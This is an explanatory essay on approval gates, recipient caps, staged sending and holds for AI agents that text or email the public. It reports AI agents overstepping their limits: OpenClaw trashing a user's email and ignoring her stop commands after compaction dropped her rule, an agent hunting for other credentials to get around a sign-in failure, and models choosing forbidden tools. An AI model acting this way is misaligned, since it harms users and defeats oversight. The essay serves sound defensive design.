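The ShakeAlert software requires at least four sensors, spaced about 20 kilometres apart, to agree before it sends an alert, and it had false readings from five. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces three of these readings to malfunctioning communications between Reno and the processing centres, a fourth to a broken seismometer, and the fifth to local noise in a built-up area. If the software had counted stations on the same failed link as one reading, it would have had only three readings and sent nothing. This is hindsight, and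 the same rule could delay or block true alerts where many stations share a link.

Other seismometers near Carson City could have provided independent evidence. A real earthquake of that size would have shaken them too, including ones whose data did not pass through the faulty link. But waiting for their data would have shortened the warning. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), an automatic report, predicted that shaking would reach Carson City about 7 seconds after the alert, Reno after 12 and South Lake Tahoe after 15. A five-second wait would have used up most of Carson City's warning but a much smaller share of the warning for people farther away.

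*ShakeAlert® System Technical Updates* (Given and de Groot, 2023) describes an "Alert Pause" that limits the first earthquake alert to a radius of 100 kilometres for five seconds. In October 2023 the software estimated the magnitude of a 4.2 earthquake near Isleton, California, as 5.7. By the end of the pause the estimate had dropped to 4.9, below the 5.0 needed for a Wireless Emergency Alert. On 4 December a mistaken estimate stayed at 5.9 from the first message to the last, so a five-second wait could not have exposed the error without a check on the stations themselves.

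Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues (2025), five members of Congress, asked USGS what safeguards validate anomalous readings before a public alert goes out. That is a better question than why nobody approved the message. KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by ‘Something Out in the Field’* quotes MyShake's count of more than 170 real alerts since 2019, and one wholly false alert is a small harm compared with their benefit.

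### Sirens for a warning meant for Alaska

At 7:08 p.m. on 29 November 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later the National Tsunami Warning Center, a federal office in Alaska, issued its first bulletin. The warning area did not include Washington State, although the centre was still evaluating the danger to other Pacific coasts. Staff at the state's Alert and Warning Center then set off all 121 of Washington's coastal tsunami sirens, according to the Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026). A state spokesperson said they acted "before fully understanding the warning" (OPB, *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren*, 2026).

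People drove to high ground in the dark, and a council member in the town of Ilwaco heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. Grays Harbor County's emergency line received more than 900 calls, according to KIRO 7's *Grays Harbor County says tsunami sirens sounded in error after Alaska earthquake* (2026), and anyone there with a real emergency had to compete with them.

The staff had good reasons to hurry. Well over 100,000 people live in the area that a tsunami could flood, and state procedure is to sound the sirens before even calling the counties, so that people have as long as possible to leave. The traffic jams are evidence that leaving takes time. The bulletin had not ruled out danger to Washington, so time spent on the phone could have left people less time to escape. An earthquake close to the state's shore would leave far less time to decide.

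The case for waiting is stronger here because the earthquake was so far away. The state's analysis estimates that the first waves from a magnitude 9.2 earthquake near Kodiak Island, Alaska, would take more than three hours to reach towns on Washington's outer coast, and most of the Aleutians are farther away. Ten minutes of checking would have used about 6% of those three hours, and the state soon established that there was no threat. The sirens also called for a riskier action than getting under a desk. In the inequality, L was small for the first several minutes and C was large.

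The state expects at least two people on duty to review a bulletin together before deciding, but its review of the incident has not yet established whether they did. Even if they did, the second reader could have made the same mistake as the first. Software could have compared the bulletin's list of warned areas with the sirens' locations in under a second. Staff could also have checked weather radio and phone alerts, which would normally carry a real warning too. No federal warning for Washington had gone out on any channel.

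The utility's agent can check similar evidence, including the laboratory's original report, yesterday's sample from the same tap, and today's samples from neighbouring taps. If one tap's reading jumps a thousandfold while its neighbours' readings stay normal, a unit error is much more likely than contamination. Fetching those records takes seconds, so the agent can check them even when a message is too urgent to wait for a person. A second copy of the model rereading the same record would be no more independent than the three stations that shared one broken link.

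### From answers to rules

Agents should not decide for themselves which messages they may send without a person. In *DelegationBench*, all ten models asked the user less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged someone else's proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking dropped from 47.5% to 4.2%. Pochampally tested three models with explicit written rules. They followed the rules in at least 97% of cases, and their only errors were needless questions. These tasks were short and synthetic, and agents have lost explicit rules partway through longer jobs.

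The operator should therefore write the tiers as plain rules and enforce them in software outside the agent. That software counts the recipients and checks the type of message. An agent may move its own message to a stricter tier but never to a looser one. In one of the two middle tiers, the message goes out after a hold unless someone stops it, and in the other it goes out only if someone approves it.

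| Tier | Messages that belong there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Send alone | Few readers, who could easily undo whatever they did; or a warning that a minute's wait would make useless, once independent evidence supports it | A reply telling one customer when repairs on her street will end; an earthquake alert |
| Send after a hold | Many readers, a mild and reversible action, and little cost to waiting | A text telling 3,000 households that the water will be off next Tuesday |
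| Send after approval | Many readers, a costly or irreversible action, and a cost of delay below the break-even | The do-not-drink text to 200,000 households |
| Never send | Messages the agent cannot know to be true, or that nobody has the right to send in this way | A witness statement to the police; bulk email to strangers who never agreed to it |

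## Approval gates and the mistakes they miss

The case for reviewing the do-not-drink text assumed a reviewer who catches 70% of wrong messages. The closest measured figure is far lower. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid software testers approved or refused a coding agent's commands, and only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the experimenters substituted for one request partway through. At that catch rate, a ten-minute review of an ordinary message is worthwhile only if each minute of delay costs less than about $280, compared with $1,430 at 70%. For rare contamination warnings, five in six of which are false, review is still worthwhile if delay costs up to about $68,000 a minute.

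How many errors an approval gate catches depends largely on what the person or check behind it can see.

### Six kinds of gate

| Gate | Basis for the decision | Errors it can catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" prompt | The sender's own intention | A click on the wrong line | Anything the sender sincerely believes |
| One approver | Whatever the request displays | Wrong audience, no authority, a test about to go out live | False content, unless the source is on the screen |
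| Two approvers | Usually the same display | A lapse by one of them | Whatever the display leaves out |
| Independent check against the source record | Records that the agent did not write | False content, such as a wrong unit | A true message that nobody should send |
| Second AI model | The text its designers feed it | Actions that nobody asked for | Misreadings that both models share |
| Approval of a plan or template | Wording and audience rules, before any event | Bad advice, unclear wording | A wrong fact on the day |

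The utility's false text would get past most of these gates. A confirmation prompt would fail as it did in Hawaii, because the sender believes the warning. An approver who sees only a calm, well-written draft has no reason to refuse it, and neither does a second approver who sees the same draft. Whoever approved a template months ago could check its wording but not today's reading.

A program that checks the unit in the laboratory's file would stop the text in under a second. It would not stop a true but needless message, such as a warning to the whole city about a fault in one street, so the utility also needs a person to decide whether to send a warning.

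### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals have long relied on two-person checks, and many wards require a second nurse to confirm the drug, dose and patient before the first nurse gives the medicine. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies, three of them of good quality. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses did the check. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that two checkers are better than one.

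At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent second check for 3,563 of them, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect. Nurses did this for 36 doses (1%). For 92.5% they did a "primed" check, in which one nurse first gave the other some of the details. Doses had 72 errors per 100 with a second check and 71 without one. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. When the check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The nurses picked those doses themselves, so the lower odds may come from their sense of when they needed help.

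A randomised simulation with 43 pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses had more favourable results for double-checking. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 assigned to check singly. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and traced skipped checks to interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a feeling that the risk was low. They also warn that each checker may rely on the other to catch errors. If two approvers work independently and each catches 70% of errors, together they catch 91%. If the second misses whatever the first misses, the pair catches only 70% and takes twice the staff time. A utility that wants two approvers should therefore send each of them the laboratory record separately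 and hide the first verdict from the second. The hospital studies can't confirm that this works, because nurses rarely checked this way.

Changes to what staff see, or to what a system will accept, have a better record. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of 2.56 million orders, found that staff entered fewer orders for the wrong patient when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record, which added no extra click. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found that photographs were associated with 40% lower odds of retract-and-reorder events, a sign of the same mistake, among children in hospital. A map of recipients could similarly help an approver notice that a message is going to the wrong people, though nobody appears to have tested this.

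Another hospital tightened its rules for accepting laboratory specimens and introduced barcodes to identify patients. Over ten years its identification errors fell from 1,023 to 58, according to *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions*. The study had no comparison hospital, but the fall was large, and much of it followed the stricter acceptance rules, which did not depend on staff being vigilant at the bedside.

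### Deferring to a machine

Unlike the second nurse, someone approving an agent's message is reviewing a machine's recommendation. Researchers call excessive trust in such recommendations automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A persuasive draft can lead an approver to make the first mistake, and a green tick from an automatic source check can lead to the second.

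In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then change their minds. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they gave up a correct judgment for a wrong one. In 29 they corrected their own mistakes. The rate for wrong advice alone would be higher than 7%, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy on easy identification tasks where the AI's advice was wrong. The public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

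Both rates are much lower than the 86% rate at which testers approved the dangerous command. One likely reason is that these people looked at the evidence themselves, whereas someone approving an agent's action usually sees only the request.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. If "reject" opens a form with five boxes and "approve" is one click, errors are more likely to get through. *Trusting the Tool* notes that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. The utility could show its duty chemist the laboratory figure and the legal limit, ask whether customers need a warning, and only then show the agent's draft.

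### How people approve what agents do

Most agents seem to work under some supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a software tool by an agent built on the company's models. About 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. A model made these judgments and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the first two figures are upper bounds. The study also did not measure the consequences of each call. The 0.8% is about 8,000 calls, and a single call can send a text to 200,000 households.

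Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, are more likely to let it run without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That approach suits code, which a programmer can usually restore, but not text messages, which will have reached people's phones by the time anyone steps in.

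People nearly always accept approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the acceptance rate as 93%, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%. A high rate proves little on its own, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would accept most of them too. Better evidence is that testers refused the planted command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

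Approvers of public messages may not do as badly as the testers did. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, a warning about tap water is easier to read than a computer command, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic reviewer. Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so 39% isn't the share of mistakes caught, but it suggests that people read requests that are rare and in plain language.

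Plain language alone is not enough, however. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those seven. They were most lenient about a phone call to the airport (88%) and strictest about a public post saying that the user was travelling (21%), which was the closest action in the experiment to a mass communication.

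### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while the testers caught only six of the 116 that it missed. Routine human approval after the model's check would therefore have added almost nothing.

The reviewer model does worse on harder cases. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses the company examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

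The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files it read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer to approve its actions, and the file contents mainly so that hidden instructions in them could not mislead the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up. The reviewer might well block a do-not-drink text from an agent whose job was to send repair notices. If the utility had told the agent to send safety warnings, the text would look authorised, and the reviewer would not see the laboratory's unit.

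The utility could instead give a second model the laboratory's report without the draft and ask it for the value and unit. The first agent's conclusion then couldn't influence the second model, but two copies of the same model would still tend to misread the report in the same way. If the unit is stored in a fixed field, an ordinary program can check it without a model.

### Why "ask me first" is not a gate

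In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to look through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger. When an agent's working text grows too long, the software replaces older parts with a summary, a step called compaction. By Yue's account, the summary left out her instruction (Willison, 2026).

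The agent began moving her email to the trash. At 6:00 p.m. she asked it what it was doing, at 6:01 she told it not to do that, and at 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept going, so she ran to the computer to stop it by hand. Fortune (2026) quotes her calling it a "rookie mistake", a diagnosis that is hers alone. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted the agent's standing instructions to "be proactive" and wondered whether she had missed one.

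Experiments make her explanation plausible. For *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran 1,323 trials with seven models. The agents never broke a rule that was in view, but after compaction they broke rules in 30% of trials. The rate was 38% when the summary had dropped the rule and zero when the rule had survived. The effect was 8.3 times as large for an organisation's own policies as for general safety norms, and "ask the duty chemist before texting customers" is an organisation's own policy.

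*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains why an agent can lose the rule during compaction but still continue its task. The agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but the rule often exists only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. A test that runs for a few minutes, or on a small inbox, may never trigger compaction.

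Chen's remedy, storing the rule separately and restoring it after each compaction, returned violations to zero. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result on another benchmark, where summaries kept an average of 17% of users' constraints and separate storage preserved most of them. Operators should do this because it takes little effort, but it only makes the agent more likely to ask for approval, and the agent can still act without asking. OpenClaw did include a gate that makes commands wait for approval, but according to its documentation, commands run without approval by default in ordinary single-user installations.

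The gate belongs in the service that sends the texts, and the agent should hold no credentials that let it send. The process has four steps:

1. The agent submits a draft, the name of a recipient list and references to its sources. Its account can do nothing else.
2. The sending service counts the recipients, runs the source check and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text or the list.
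3. An approver signs in with an account that the agent cannot use, and releases or rejects the draft.
4. The service computes the fingerprint again and sends the text only if the two match.

The last step guards against a change between approval and sending. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that binds approval to the exact action in this way and also blocks any action whose history is incomplete. In a simulated office, the gate cut the rate at which one agent carried out unsafe actions from 43.3% to 5.0%.

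The operator also has to block ways around the approval gate. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent that could not sign in began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. If someone left a password for the texting service in a file, an agent could use it to send messages without approval. The false tip to the Philadelphia police went through a public web form that needed no password, so an agent that drafts warnings should not have open access to the web either.

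### What the approver should see

Hossain and colleagues also tested how much the display matters. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens to rule on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the action's exact details approved 43%, and those who saw the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. The rate fell to 24% when the screen also combined the relevant steps into one sentence about what the action would do, though that last improvement could be chance, since only 20 people used each screen. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%, and the typical decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds.

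Seventeen extra seconds are trivial beside a ten-minute review. For the utility's false text, with invented readings, the screen could look like this:

| Item | What the duty chemist sees |
|---|---|
| Exact text | The whole message with the sender's name, as a phone will display it |
| Recipients, counted by the sending service | 200,000 households (a typical repair notice goes to 3,000) |
| Map | The entire supply area shaded, with one sampled tap marked |
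| Laboratory's own report | 4 micrograms per litre; the limit is 10 |
| Figure the agent used | 4 milligrams per litre |
| Other readings | 4 micrograms at this tap yesterday, 3 to 5 at neighbouring taps today |
| Missing evidence | No repeat sample |
| Status | Live, not a drill; no other text on this subject today |
| If nobody answers | The deputy's phone rings at 14:03 and the operations manager's at 14:06; the text stays unsent |

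Someone with no knowledge of chemistry could spot the error from two rows, because the units differ and the only evidence for a citywide warning comes from a single tap. The approver should still be a chemist rather than a press officer, because a chemist would find a thousandfold jump absurd even if the agent had copied its mistake into every row.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about approving agents' actions. They recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. With a single "reject" button, the utility's agent might take the chemist's refusal as a complaint about wording and submit a politer version of the same false warning. One button should return the text for rewriting, and another should block any version of the warning until new evidence arrives.

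An approval gate also needs a rule for when nobody responds. Anthropic's automatic reviewer ends the job if it has blocked too many actions and there is nobody to ask, which suits code that can wait until morning. If the water really is contaminated, people keep drinking it while the request sits unread. Holding the text is still the right default for an unconfirmed reading, because most such warnings are false, but the utility must then have someone on call at all hours. If a separate laboratory confirms the result and that lowers the chance of error to 1%, sending without review has an expected cost of $10,000. Waiting costs $1,000 a minute, so it reaches the same amount in about ten minutes. A confirmed warning could reasonably go out without approval at that point.

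### When approval becomes a habit

Critics of approval gates say that people come to approve everything by reflex, and the fall from 17% to 5% over a session is good evidence for this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. A gate can also do harm if it makes the operator feel safe enough to drop other safeguards.

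The usual reply is to have fewer gates. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives the example of two systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and another that sends five hundred. The first reviewer reads every request, while the second approves a malicious one somewhere after the three-hundredth. Microsoft has likewise argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

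Yan's experiment complicates this. Some participants set their own standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who had to approve everything. This may be because a request seems more legitimate when it arrives under a rule the user wrote. Eighteen prompts are also too few to cause much fatigue. Fewer requests probably help someone who would otherwise face hundreds a day, but they don't ensure that the person reads the rest.

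Independent evidence on the screen gives the approver something to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also suggests improving the approver's working conditions by rotating people between tasks, flagging hasty approvals and removing incentives to approve by default. The utility could remove one such incentive by never judging its chemists on how quickly they clear requests. The support for these measures comes more from reasoning and research into other kinds of automation than from trials with agents.

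An operator can test whether these checks work by planting errors. The sending service occasionally presents a false draft, records the approver's decision and then immediately tells them the draft was planted. Such tests can also show which errors and steps people miss. In the hospital simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff found or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards, but only 55% noticed a wrong drug, and they carried out a median of one of the seven double-check steps. If the utility's chemists catch 14 of 20 planted errors in a year, the true catch rate is probably between 46% and 88%. That range is wide, but it rules out 13.6% and gives the operator a measured rate, rather than an invented one, for deciding which messages to review.

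A planted warning must never be able to reach the public, as Ontario's test alert did. The service should mark the draft as a test, using a mark that neither the agent nor the approver can see or change, and should refuse to send it even if the approver approves it. An approver who has seen several planted warnings may also dismiss a real one as another test, so rejecting a warning should always trigger a call to the laboratory.

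## Rate limits, staged sending and holds

If a duty chemist overlooks a wrong unit in a text and approves it, the text can reach 200,000 households in ten minutes. Limits on how quickly and how widely a message is sent can keep most copies from going out, and they also apply to messages that nobody reviews. The evidence for these limits comes from software releases and bulk email, where operators use them routinely. Nobody appears to have published a trial of them on AI agents that message the public.

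### Caps that the agent cannot raise

An operator can tell an agent to text no more than 5,000 people, but the agent may not comply. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models 200 tasks written to tempt them into using forbidden tools. Even with an explicit list of permitted tools in their instructions, the models chose a forbidden one in 4% to 37% of tasks. The rate fell to zero when a separate program hid the forbidden tools from the models. A cap therefore belongs in the sending service, beside the approval gate.

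As Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *RATION*, most access rules assume users who act slowly. Many also judge one action at a time, so an agent can do a lot of damage through actions that are each permitted. In their system, a program outside the model keeps running totals and blocks any action that would break a limit such as "at most 3 emails sent". It also sets softer thresholds at the level that 95% of earlier harmless runs stayed under. When an agent crosses one, the program prompts it to reconsider and raises the threshold by half. That suits a coding agent with an unusual job, but a cap on text messages should stay fixed until a person changes it, because a cap that grew by half at each refusal would be more than seven times as high after five refusals.

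A cap on mass messaging has to count the people contacted rather than the agent's actions. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to tools, requires tool providers to limit how often agents call their tools, and the system in *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) allows 400 tool calls per task. If one call can text 200,000 households, a 400-call limit still allows 80 million texts.

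For its repair notices, which typically go to 3,000 households, the utility could set these caps:

| Cap | Setting | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients per message | 5,000 | A local notice sent to the whole city |
| Recipients per hour, across all messages | 10,000 | A large message split into small ones |
| Texts per household per day | 2 | A fault that keeps texting the same people |

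The first cap alone would have stopped the false do-not-drink text, since the agent sent it from the account it used for repair notices. But an agent may respond to a refusal by sending 40 batches of 5,000, and the hourly cap would not stop it until the third batch, after 10,000 households had received the text. The Model Context Protocol recommends returning such errors to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This helps with a mistyped date, but here it could lead the agent to split the send into batches. It is safer for the service to freeze the draft at the first refusal and call a person.

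All copies of the agent must share one hourly cap. Otherwise, twenty copies, each limited to 10,000 recipients an hour, could text the entire city in an hour without any of them exceeding its own limit. The utility should add up messages across copies, as Gmail does across a domain and its subdomains. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, 2,500 messages a day from a company's main domain and 2,500 from a subdomain count as 5,000, the level at which Gmail applies its rules for bulk senders.

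### A missing audience must block the message

On 20 February 2026 Cloudflare, which carries internet traffic for other companies, started an automatic task to delete blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted it to handle. The task queried a database for the blocks awaiting deletion but left the filter's value empty. The database treated the empty value as no filter and returned every block, and the task began deleting them all. By the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later, it had withdrawn 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks (Tuber and Trumic, 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*). Some customers' services became unreachable, and full restoration took about six hours from the start of the outage.

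The company had tested what happens when a customer makes this kind of change, but not when a program makes it unprompted. An operator who tests a messaging form only by filling it in by hand could leave the same gap.

Los Angeles County's January 2025 wildfire alert went to the whole county after the target area staff had drawn on a map disappeared, according to Firehouse's *Technology Wasn't Responsible for Altadena, CA, Wildfire Alert Failures, Company Says* (2025). The vendor's fix warns the sender when an alert without a target area will reach the whole county (CBS News, *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, 2025). An agent may confirm the warning and send the alert anyway, so a warning is not enough.

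**The sending service must refuse any message whose audience field is missing, empty or unreadable, or names a list that does not exist.** Software must never treat such a field as meaning "everyone". *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, likewise recommends refusing by default any tool call that software cannot parse. To text the whole city, the sender should have to name a list called "all customers", which needs its own permission.

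The agent should also state how many people it expects to reach. If it expects 3,000 and the list holds 200,000, the service blocks the message, even though the list and the text are valid. This check takes almost no work and catches a wrong list that a missing-value check would pass. It does not catch an agent that intends to text everyone, as the utility's agent did.

Blocking an alert can also hurt people. If the service blocks an alert about a real fire because the target area is missing, people near the fire get no warning. The service should therefore report the refusal immediately and phone someone who can redraw the area.

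### How speed limits exposure

If a service texts r households a minute from a list of N, and someone stops it after T minutes, an erroneous message has reached r × T households, up to N. A true message takes N ÷ r minutes to reach everyone, so lowering r limits how far an error spreads but delays true messages.

At 20,000 texts a minute, an erroneous message stopped after three minutes will have reached 60,000 households, which cost $240,000 in the worked example. At 1,000 a minute, it will have reached 3,000 and cost $12,000. But at the slower rate, a true warning would take 200 minutes to reach everyone, and the average household would wait 100 minutes instead of five.

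Documented limits vary widely. *How we use GOV.UK Notify* reports a limit of 24,000 messages a minute and 8 million a day for the British government's main email account, and the team sets the limit in its own software a tenth lower. The Dutch service Notify NL accepts 3,000 requests a minute, so it would need 67 minutes to send 200,000 texts if each request carried one. The British limit would do little to contain an error, because it would let the same number of messages go out in just over eight minutes. It is probably meant to protect the system from overload.

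A slow start avoids most of this trade-off. The utility could send 1,000 texts a minute for three minutes and 20,000 a minute after that. If someone stopped an erroneous message within those three minutes, it would reach no more than 3,000 households. A true warning would reach the last household less than three minutes later than at full speed.

Cloudflare's outage is a rough real-world example of how low speed limits damage. The task deleted address blocks one after another and would have needed more than three hours to delete them all. Engineers took 50 minutes to find and stop it, and a much faster task could have deleted every block in that time.

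### Sending to a small group first

Staged sending adds a pause in which someone can check for problems. Software companies call the same idea a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment followed by an evaluation. If a faulty release fails 20% of requests but only 5% of traffic goes through it, 1% of all requests fail. That small share is easy to miss in the overall figures, so Google recommends monitoring the first group separately.

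For a message, let n be the size of the first group, and q the chance that any one recipient reports the error during the wait. If one report is enough to stop the send and people report independently, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − q)^n

and the expected number of people who receive the error is

n + (1 − q)^n × (N − n)

With n = 2,000 and q = 0.1%, the probability of detection is about 86%, and expected exposure falls from 200,000 to about 28,800. If q is 0.01% instead, the probability of detection drops to about 18%, and expected exposure is about 164,000.

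| Sending plan | Expected exposure, q = 0.1% | Expected exposure, q = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| 2,000, then the rest | 28,800 | 164,000 |
| 5,300, then the rest | 6,300 | 120,000 |
| 29,000, then the rest | 29,000 | 38,400 |
| 2,000, then 20,000, then the rest | 4,700 | 38,100 |

If the operator sends to only one group before the rest, the best size for that group is about 5,300 when q is 0.1% and about 29,000 when q is 0.01%. Operators rarely know q in advance, and sending in three stages does at least as well in both columns, though it requires a second wait. Google likewise recommends a small first stage followed by larger ones.

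These figures assume that staff act on the first complaint. If they dismiss the first two as noise and act only on the third, the chance of detecting the error with a first group of 2,000 and q at 0.1% falls from 86% to 32%, and expected exposure rises to about 136,000. Whoever watches the replies should therefore be authorized to pause the send after one specific complaint.

The value of q depends on what recipients can recognise. People notice a wrong name, a broken link, a second copy of the same text, or a notice about a street they don't live on. They cannot taste the difference between 4 micrograms and 4 milligrams per litre. If one household in a million could tell that the do-not-drink text was false, a first group of 2,000 would expose it 0.2% of the time. In the earlier estimate, a rare contamination warning had about an 83% chance of being false, and that chance would barely change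 if none of the 2,000 reported a problem. Finding a plausible falsehood requires a check that doesn't rely on recipients, such as the source check at the approval gate.

An operator can raise q by sending the message first to people who are likely to spot an error. If 20 of the utility's chemists and engineers received the text first, and each had, say, a 20% chance of spotting the error independently, the group would detect it about 99% of the time. The real rate could be lower because colleagues may all trust the same wrong record. Testing on staff also wouldn't show that the public list contains the wrong streets, so ordinary notices still need a first group drawn from the real audience. For those notices, Google advises choosing a representative group and waiting long enough to get a useful signal. A text sent at 3 a.m. meets neither condition because the recipients are asleep.

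### Holds

Gmail's "undo send" holds each email for a few seconds before sending it, and Gmail cannot recall the email after that, as University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail* explains. The hold lasts five seconds by default and can be extended to 30, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*.

A hold of a few seconds is enough for a person who notices a missing attachment just after clicking send. An agent that has misread a unit is unlikely to notice the mistake five seconds later, so a hold on its messages works only if somebody else looks at them. If the person on duty has a 5% chance of seeing the notification in any given minute, they have a 40% chance of looking at the message during a ten-minute hold and a 95% chance during a one-hour hold. If they catch 70% of the errors they see, the ten-minute hold stops 28% of wrong messages and the one-hour hold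 stops 67%.

If nobody looks, the message still goes out, which is why only mild notices belong in the hold tier.

The sending service should time the hold. The agent may withdraw its message but not shorten the hold, and any change to the text or the recipient list should restart it. When the hold ends, the service should reread the source record before sending. If a repair crew has since moved the work announced in the message to Wednesday, for example, the service should send the message back for rewriting, even if no person has looked at it.

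### Automatic stops

Software can also halt a send automatically when it detects signs of trouble. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending for your entire Amazon SES account* shows how to build this for Amazon's bulk email service. An alarm tracks either the bounce rate (the share of emails that mail systems permanently reject) or the complaint rate (the share that recipients report as spam). When that rate crosses the operator's threshold, the alarm triggers a short program that switches off sending.

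AWS places an account under review if its bounce rate goes above 5% or its complaint rate above 0.1%, so it advises customers to set their own alarms lower. It may pause the account at 10% bounces or 0.5% complaints. These thresholds protect the reputation of servers that many customers share, and unwanted mail can trigger them whether it is true or false.

Such a stop would probably have ended the AI Village's autumn campaign early. Most of the 300 emails went to invented addresses, so a 5% bounce limit applied from the twentieth email onward would have halted sending almost at once. It would have done little to stop the December thank-you emails, which went to real addresses. A limit on complaint rates might have stopped those, but Gmail calculates its spam rate only once a day, which is far too slow for a text that reaches a city in ten minutes.

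The utility needs a faster signal, such as replies and calls. Suppose a repair notice normally brings two complaints or puzzled replies per 1,000 texts, and the service stops the send if the first 1,000 texts bring eight or more. The service would stop a correct notice by chance about once in 900 sends. If an error raised the rate to ten per 1,000, the service would stop the send 78% of the time. Both figures assume that people reply independently, which could easily be false if neighbours discuss the notice in a group chat.

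Mistakenly stopping a repair notice does little harm. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises engineers to roll back a release before diagnosing the problem. Nobody can roll back a sent text, so the nearest equivalent is to pause the unsent ones and then investigate.

A true contamination warning would also set off a surge of calls and replies, because frightened people ask questions. If that surge stopped the send automatically, people who had not yet been warned would keep drinking the water. For warnings, a jump in replies should alert a person who can decide whether to stop the send, while a jump in delivery failures or duplicates can still pause it automatically.

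The AWS design switches off email in one geographic region, so a company that sends from several must install it in each. It also blocks all of the account's email in that region, including any correction. The utility's stop should block the agent's account, and the utility should keep a separate account, which the agent cannot use, for telling people about the mistake.

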